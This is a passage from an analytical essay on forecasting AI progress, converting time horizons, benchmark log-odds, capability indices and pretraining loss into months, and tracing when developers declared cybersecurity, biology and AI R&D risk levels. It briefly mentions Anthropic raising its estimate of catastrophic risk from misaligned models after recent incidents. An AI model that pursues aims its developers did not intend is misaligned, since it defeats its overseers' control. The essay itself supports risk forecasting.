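It is hard to tell whether the two horizons still grow in parallel. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers for each AI, and as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out, better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. When an AI starts to solve a few very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and drops below 80% at a shorter task length, so the AI would look less reliable on easy tasks even though it had not got worse at them.

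One way around this is to give all AIs the same value of β. Nguyen and Fithian found that a common β predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's separate values on almost every measure they tried. But it also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every AI, so the two horizons have the same doubling time by assumption. The better predictions are some evidence that this assumption is reasonable.

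METR's 80% horizons may also be about ten times too long, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It argues that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current rate. If the error is the same for every model, AI reaches both ends of the 80% window a year later than METR's figures imply, and the interval between them doesn't change.

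### When each doubling is faster than the last

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling from 16 hours takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The running example then works out like this:

| Stretch | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 16 to 32 hours | 3.60 months |
| 32 to 64 hours | 3.24 months |
| 64 to 128 hours | 2.92 months |
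| 128 to 167 hours (0.38 of a doubling) | about 1.0 month |
| Total | about 10.8 months |

With a constant doubling time the total is 12.2 months, so the acceleration saves less than a month and a half. In general, *n* doublings take d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where *d* is the time for the first doubling and *r* is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, here 0.9.

Shrinking doubling times shorten long windows more than short ones. The 8.6 doublings from 16 hours to three working years take 31 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only about 21 if each doubling is again 10% shorter than the last.

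The calculation is more sensitive to the starting doubling time. A measured doubling time is an average over the models in the fit, so if doublings have been getting faster, the next one will be faster than the average. Suppose the last four doublings averaged 3.6 months and each took 10% less time than the one before. The next would then take about 2.7 months, and the whole window would last about eight. If growth is superexponential, starting from METR's fitted figure therefore overestimates the length of the window.

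There are decent theoretical reasons to expect doublings to get faster. One is that AI may eventually reach the infinite horizon described earlier, which it never would through steady doubling. Each further doubling may also require fewer new skills. Someone who can keep a project on course for a month can often do so for a year, whereas going from one-minute to twelve-minute tasks, the same 3.6 doublings, may require learning to program. Kwa and colleagues add that training AI to act as an agent and, eventually, automating AI research are more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it.

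The conversion also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on human reliability: the longest tasks on which AI succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. People also fail more often on long tasks, so this is an easier standard than a fixed 50%. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It would cross the running example's window in about six months, and it becomes infinite once AI is at least as reliable as people at every task length. It grows so quickly partly because a small rise in the AI success curve moves the point where it crosses the human curve a long way when the two curves fall at similar rates.

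METR's own horizons are weaker evidence of superexponential growth. Their doubling times get shorter as the start date moves from 2019 to 2023 to 2024, as superexponential growth would predict, but a single jump from a slow steady rate to a fast one would produce the same pattern. Reinforcement learning could have caused such a jump. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits a jump better. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, by late 2026 it should have been well below its average of 88.6 days since 2024. The new tasks make this comparison rough.

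Earlier data also favoured steady doubling. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In August 2025, METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. In a forum discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter compared this with the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The shortfall counts against such a steep curve but is little evidence for or against a 10% shrinkage in doubling time.

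Growth could slow down instead. Kwa and colleagues say this could happen if companies cannot keep increasing computing power at the present rate, though better algorithms could make up part of the loss. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the running example would take almost 14 months.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the measurements do not show which growth curve is right. This uncertainty is tolerable over 3.4 doublings because, if the starting doubling time is right, making each doubling take 10% more or less time than the last changes the estimate by less than two months.

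## Converting benchmark scores and capability indices into months

For many thresholds outside software, such as those in biology, a benchmark score is the only measurement available. A typical benchmark has a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. As AI improves, its score rises slowly at first, quickly once it can start answering the middling questions, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. The scores therefore form an S-curve over time. Extending a straight line from the steep part soon gives scores that are too high, and eventually scores above the benchmark's maximum.

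### Log-odds

The usual remedy is to convert each score *p* into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and take the logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 98.8% | 81 to 1 | 4.4 |

Each row multiplies the odds by nine, so the rows are evenly spaced in log-odds. The first two steps are also equal in percentage points, and the two scales diverge only after 90%. If AI took a year to make each of those two steps, a straight line through the percentages would predict a score of 130% a year later, while a straight line through the log-odds would predict 98.8%.

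The time between two scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by the rate at which log-odds are rising. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking contest in three months of 2025, a gain of 2.15 in log-odds. Going from 76% to 90% requires a further gain of 1.05, which would take about a month and a half at the same rate. Three months after reaching 76%, the score would be 96%.

METR's time-horizon curve gives some reason to expect log-odds to rise steadily. An AI with horizon h has odds of (h/t)^β of completing a task of length t, so if β is 1, its odds on tasks of a fixed length double whenever its horizon doubles. On a benchmark of only 167-hour tasks, the running example's window would then be a rise in score from about 9%, the success rate of an AI with a 16-hour horizon, to 50%.

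The pace of progress depends heavily on the benchmark. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released 56 days earlier. The last column of the table is an extrapolation from those two models.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Gain in log-odds | Time from Astra to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
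| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 | 1.3 months |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 | 2.5 months |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 | 6.3 months |

These tests all measure hacking ability, but the longest estimate is almost five times the shortest. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, and Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so some of the spread is probably noise. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, and a score of 0% has no finite log-odds to extrapolate from.

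### Saturation

A score of 100%, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, has no finite log-odds either. Scores become less informative well before they reach 100%. On a 20-question test, going from 10 correct answers to 11 adds 0.2 to the log-odds, while going from 18 to 19 adds 0.75. One lucky answer near 100% therefore shifts an estimated interval almost four times as much as one near 50%.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower the maximum score. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, an AI that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and its progress will seem to stop there. Treating 95% as the maximum fixes this, but only if the number of mistakes is known.

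Developers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but a score of 30% on the new test isn't directly comparable with 95% on the old one. Measuring progress over several years requires a way to link scores on the two tests.

### How a capability index joins benchmarks

Models that took both tests provide the link. Suppose model A scores 10% on a benchmark and model B scores 50%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. B is 2.2 log-odds above A, and C is 2.2 above B, so C is 4.4 above A even though they never took the same test. B's two scores also show that the second benchmark is 2.2 harder than the first. (This assumes that scores on both benchmarks rise equally steeply with ability.)

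The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, the method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. The standard form of such a model is:

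log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model's estimated ability is higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark's estimated difficulty is higher if able models do badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but the overlapping results determine both, as they did for A, B and C.

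Epoch AI's capability scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Faults in benchmarks carry over to any index built from them. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise a model for particular tests, which inflates its score. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results for each model to keep the scores stable and fair.

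### From index points to months

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits the data at April 2024 instead and finds a rise of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards.

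A ten-point gap takes 8.6 months at 14 points a year and 8 months at 15 points a year, so the choice between those two rates hardly matters. At the early rate of 8 points a year, the same gap takes 15 months. A forecaster who had used the early rate in 2024 would have expected the next ten points to take almost twice as long as they did.

In early September 2026, just before Astra's release, the highest public score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The score's 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8, so it could be off by nearly three months of progress in either direction.

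The top score had not accelerated a second time by that point. It rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. A gradual speed-up would be a problem for the method, because Epoch AI looked for a single date on which the pace changed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

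Not every company has followed the industry trend. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI led the industry after its speed-up, so its trend nearly matched the industry's. An estimate of when Anthropic will cross its next threshold should therefore use Anthropic's recent rate, which the industry figure understates if nostalgebraist is right.

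Scores for later models come from Anthropic's own version of the index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December, gives 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Points on this version differ in size from those on Epoch AI's public one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 are 29 points apart on Anthropic's version and 21 on Epoch AI's, so dividing a gap on one version by a rate from the other would give the wrong number of months.

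### Why equal gaps can differ in danger

The fitted model determines what counts as an equal step in ability, and it contains no information about harm. An AI might gain ten points mostly by improving at mathematics while barely improving at hacking, or the reverse. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but these help only if the threshold concerns one of those subjects.

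Even within one subject, similar improvements can add different amounts of danger. Suppose a task has ten steps, an AI must get all of them right, and its chances on each are independent. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise from 80% to 95% per step is about the same distance in log-odds, but it raises the chance of completing the task from 11% to 60%, so it matters far more to someone worried about the completed task.

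This is a good reason to use an index to estimate the general pace of progress, and a test of the specific danger to judge whether a threshold has been reached.

### Two simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests of this kind, building simulated company networks and recording whether a model can break in and complete an attack without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten it.

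Going from no successes to nothing but successes has no finite size in log-odds, but the dates still give an interval.

| Counted by | Small network | Hardest network | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's results | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| Release of the first successful model | April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Release, OpenAI's models only | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.4 months |

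The last row starts with GPT-5.5, the second model to beat the small network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Comparing models from one developer removes any effect of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

The interval between results is longer mainly because AISI published the second result three months after Astra's release. The release dates are better for estimating the pace of AI progress. The result dates show how much warning someone relying on AISI's announcements would have had, though the public was already using Astra by the second announcement.

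The test conditions limit what the later threshold means. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although the network was hardened and AISI had not planted a way in. If the models would have failed without the extra access, AI had not yet crossed the intended threshold, and the true interval is longer than the table shows. Active defenders might also have stopped the models, but neither this network nor the small one had any. AISI's simulations generally have no defenders, and AISI says they also lack the defensive software of well-protected real networks and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts.

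The public ECI scores would have been little help in predicting the change in performance on the hardest network. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, a gain of about two months at the usual rate. Sol still failed on that network, but Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded every time.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that companies should track pretraining loss, a scale that doesn't depend on test questions, and use it to set shared safety limits. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct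 token. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it would be 2.

A model's loss in predicting text has the advantage of reflecting a wide range of abilities in one number. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage of training. The loss saturates less readily than a benchmark score, although it can't fall to zero, because text is never wholly predictable.

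Pachocki also linked levels of loss to new abilities. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), the figures were:

| Loss on OpenAI's data | What Pachocki reported |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities expected, kind unknown |

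*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki expects to matter next would take four and a half to just over six months, compared with roughly three years at the old rate. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November, so at the new rate the company would reach that range by February or March 2027.

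That date depends on the fast rate lasting, and there is a decent case that it won't. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its spring 2026 model then combined two years of research, and quick gains followed from computing power the company had not been able to use well before. On this account, much of the drop was catching up, and a forecaster should expect a slower rate once OpenAI has caught up. The fast rate is also estimated from less than a year of models.

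The ECI did not accelerate to match the loss. METR has suggested that this is because pretraining loss doesn't measure how well models use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and models differ in this ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

A more basic problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. At the old rate, a fall of 0.002 represents about a month of progress, yet OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit based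 on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured how much AI capabilities improve without a fall in loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, about half the overall rate of improvement. If that rate also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, AI would cross a threshold ten ECI points away in about 17 months even if loss stopped falling.

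Loss also can't be compared across companies. OpenAI measures it on its own code and Anthropic on different data in different units, so Fable 5.2's 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 don't show which model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A shared set of test texts would help, but companies would also have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens, as Ivanov did.

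For now, a forecaster can estimate when one company will reach a particular level of loss, but has little idea what its models will be able to do at that level. Pachocki matched the abilities in the table to levels of loss after OpenAI had seen those abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

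## When developers declared each risk level, 2023 to 2026

Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss only after OpenAI's models had shown those abilities. Developers also declare risk levels after the fact, but they name the danger itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each assigned named risk levels to specific models on known dates.

### What the levels mean

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for making a biological weapon that were too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine could find. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise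 the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the policy as labelling ASL-2 the "current system" and ASL-3 the "next level of risk".

Under its framework of 18 December 2023, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it removed the Low and Medium ratings, dropped persuasion, and replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement.

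Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 May 2024. The company sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. A model that passes the alert threshold has not reached the Critical Capability Level, but Google thinks a successor could reach it within months.

The table gives the main designations, dated by when each company published its judgement.

| Company | Domain | Designation | Model | Date |
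|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | ASL-2 | Claude models of the time | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | Biology | ASL-3 safeguards | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Biology | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI R&D | Threshold met | None named | 10 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Persuasion | Medium | GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 |
| OpenAI | Biology | Medium | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 |
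| OpenAI | Biology | High | ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Model autonomy | Medium | o3-mini | 31 January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Medium | Deep research | 25 February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Critical not ruled out | Astra | 7 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Critical | Astra | 1 September 2026 |
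| Google DeepMind | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold passed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Biology | Alert threshold passed | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 |

### Biology in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic took 611 days, or 20 months, to go from ASL-2 to ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because its testers found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete, the new protections included stronger security against theft of the model and AI systems that checked conversations for dangerous content. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic called ASL-3 a precaution for Opus 4, but it ruled out a need for ASL-4.

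The 20 months start on the day Anthropic published its scale, when its models were already at ASL-2. Some model must have reached ASL-2 earlier, so the time between the first ASL-2 model and the first ASL-3 model was probably longer.

OpenAI's record has a better starting point because its models began at Low and moved up. Its first Medium rating, for persuasion, was marginal. OpenAI tested whether text written by GPT-4o or by people changed readers' political opinions more. GPT-4o's text was less persuasive overall but did better in three of the twelve comparisons.

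Five weeks later, OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for biological and similar weapons after finding that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A High rating requires that a model meaningfully help novices. OpenAI first gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The two ratings were 308 days apart.

All three companies issued warnings about biological risk within 71 days. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, OpenAI declared its High level 56 days later, and Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed its alert threshold 15 days after that. Google's alert is a weaker statement than the other two, but all three warnings concerned much the same risk, that a model could help people with little expertise make a known weapon.

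Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made their biology designations within little more than two months of each other, which is some evidence that the declarations reflected what the models could do. Counting from when each company published its framework is misleading. On that count, the wait for a designation was 20 months at Anthropic, 19 at OpenAI and 14.5 at Google, but most of the difference comes from when the frameworks were published, which was up to eight months apart.

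### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave its first Medium rating in cybersecurity to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, because of the agent's results on hacking challenges. OpenAI released the product on 2 February 2025 and published the rating 23 days later, on 25 February.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. In November 2025, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High but expected models to do so "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short. Some accounts incorrectly name GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, as the first model at High.

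OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). In the full system card published the same day, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

Sol is probably mistaken for the first model at High because, in August 2026, OpenAI named it as an example of an earlier model that it had assessed at that level. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 54 days after it released Sol on 9 July, but 208 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model at High.

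### From High to Critical

That interval is 183 days, or about six months, if it ends on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It is 208 days, or 6.8 months, if it ends on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that the model met the threshold.

The later date is the better endpoint for measuring progress, because by then OpenAI believed the model met the definition. The August date is more useful for planning, because OpenAI started tightening its security as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical, and any other company with similar rules would have to do the same.

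OpenAI declared its last two cybersecurity levels 6.8 months apart. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double about 1.9 times in that period. The running example's window, from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, is 3.4 doublings, which would take about 12 months at the same rate, nearly twice as long.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

The dates for Google are when it issued warnings, and by the end of 2025 it had not declared that any model had reached a Critical Capability Level. In its June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches that level if its help cuts the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

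In November 2025, Google reported that its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had also passed the cybersecurity alert threshold without reaching the level itself. By then, the alert had lasted at least five months. OpenAI declared its first High rating in cybersecurity about eight months after Google's alert, but the two companies define their levels differently, so this gap doesn't measure one company's lead over the other.

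In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than its Critical ones. Once it has declared both a Tracked and a Critical level in one domain, outsiders will be able to calculate the time between the two declarations, as they could with OpenAI's Medium and High.

### Anthropic's 2026 designations in biology

By 2026 Anthropic no longer relied on its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February version of the Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet.

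Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to stand in for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

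CB-1 is close to the ability that worried Anthropic's testers in May 2025. If the count starts then, the interval between the two biology thresholds had lasted 467 days by 1 September 2026 and had not ended. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised the definition of the upper threshold in the meantime.

The same system card also gives a risk rating that is easy to confuse with these levels. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The change doesn't mean that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

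### The share-offering filings

Unusually, Anthropic declared its threshold for AI R&D in an S-1, the registration statement it had to file in the United States before selling shares to the public, which discloses business risks to investors. Anthropic filed the original on 26 October 2026 and changed what it said about the threshold in two amendments. News stories differ on whether Anthropic had met the threshold or was about to, mostly because they describe different versions of the filing.

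*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened, but it did not yet claim to be near the threshold. Gizmodo found that the sentence making that claim first appeared in the next version, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).

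Anthropic filed that version on 2 November. The company now stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had failed in the past to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The wording of the threshold is about the pace of progress, but some coverage described these statements as a warning that Claude was close to recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. TechCrunch applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to the threshold.

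In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It removed the sentence about current models and explained that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met based on expectations.

One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. METR (2026), which had tested an early version in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible with the filing, because the system card covers one model while the filing describes where Anthropic expects its research to go.

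Anthropic's decision is firmly dated to 10 November, but that date is a poor estimate of when the pace changed. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them. The doubling could still have been some months away, or it could already have happened. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the decision, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

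The policy has no lower AI R&D threshold, so the date doesn't complete an interval either. The nearest thing to a starting point is 1 September, when Anthropic judged in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research was in line with existing trends. Anthropic declared the threshold met 70 days later. That gap shows how quickly a company's assessment can change, but AI may have improved quite steadily throughout.

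### Comparing the gaps

The next table shows the intervals that can be calculated from the dates. "More than" means the interval had not ended by the date of the last assessment in the company's documents.

| Company and domain | Levels | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | ASL-2 to ASL-3 | 611 | 20.1 |
| Anthropic, biology | ASL-3 (later CB-1) to CB-2 | More than 467 | More than 15.3 |
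| OpenAI, biology | Medium to High | 308 | 10.1 |
| OpenAI, biology | High to Critical | More than 413 | More than 13.6 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Medium to High | 345 | 11.3 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High to Critical | 208 | 6.8 |
| OpenAI, autonomy (later self-improvement) | Medium to High | More than 370 | More than 12.2 |

OpenAI's unfinished biology interval runs to 3 September 2026, when the company released Astra and listed it as Critical only in cybersecurity. Its unfinished autonomy interval runs to 5 February 2026, when OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

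In February 2026, after the first High rating in cybersecurity, these dates would have suggested that risk levels in biology and cybersecurity were rising at about the same pace. Cybersecurity reached Medium 166 days after biology and High 203 days after biology. Both domains took ten or eleven months to go from Medium to High.

Cybersecurity then went from High to Critical in under seven months, while biology had already been at High for twice as long without reaching Critical. OpenAI uses the same level names in both domains, but the gap between High and Critical evidently isn't the same size in each.

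The technology probably explains part of this difference. Hacking suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an attack works, whereas biology experiments are slow. Slow experiments also delay the testing of models, so a company could take months longer to recognise that a model is Critical in biology than in cybersecurity.

The distance between High and Critical may also be greater in biology. OpenAI's High level covers helping novices with known biological threats. Its Critical level requires a model to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

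Using each domain's last interval to predict its next one would have worked badly in both cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, the last interval was 345 days. Adding that to the date of the first High rating, in February 2026, would have predicted a Critical rating on 16 January 2027, but OpenAI declared one four and a half months earlier. In biology, the last interval was 308 days, which would have predicted a Critical rating on 21 May 2026. More than three months after that date, OpenAI had still not declared one. The prediction was too late in cybersecurity and too early in biology, so no single correction for accelerating progress would have fixed both.

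OpenAI's three finished intervals average 287 days, but this average is of limited use because it leaves out the slow intervals that haven't ended yet. The unfinished biology interval is already longer than any of the three.

### How much notice the companies gave

Developers sometimes announce that a level is close before they declare it. The time between the announcement and the declaration is shorter than the intervals between levels, but anyone preparing for the next level can act on the announcement.

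| Notice | Date of notice | Designation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sees a substantial probability that its next model will need ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| OpenAI expects High in biology in the near future | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 142 days |
| OpenAI expects High in cybersecurity in the near future | 19 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 78 days |
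| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Anthropic may imminently meet its AI R&D threshold | 2 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 8 days |

Anthropic gave the first of these notices in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI gave the second in its system card for deep research. In June 2025, about a month before it declared the High level, OpenAI repeated its biology warning and described how it was strengthening its safeguards.

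The lead times were much shorter in 2026, but this does not establish a trend. The three earlier notices were forecasts about models the companies had yet to release. By August 2026 OpenAI was already testing Astra, so its notice was a preliminary result. Anthropic had to keep its filing up to date for investors, and might otherwise have said nothing until it had made its decision.

The table also includes only notices that were followed by a designation. When Google issued its cybersecurity alert in June 2025, it similarly expected that a model might reach the level in the next few months, but Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it by November. A defender who acted on every notice would have prepared early for Google's level, and would have had between 78 and 142 days to prepare for the levels that Anthropic and OpenAI declared up to February 2026.

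## What the gaps between declared risk levels measure

Each date in the record marks a company's decision. The gap between two decisions measures the pace of AI progress only if the company acted equally promptly both times, required the same evidence and kept its definitions fixed. Predicting the next gap from the last one also requires the levels to be evenly spaced. None of these conditions holds reliably, though some departures from them matter much less than others.

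### Dating a crossing between two tests

A company tests a model and finds it below a threshold. Some months later it tests a better model and finds it above. The first crossing happened somewhere between the two tests, and nobody can tell when. Statisticians call this interval censoring. (The interval in the name is the window of uncertainty around one date, not the time between two thresholds.)

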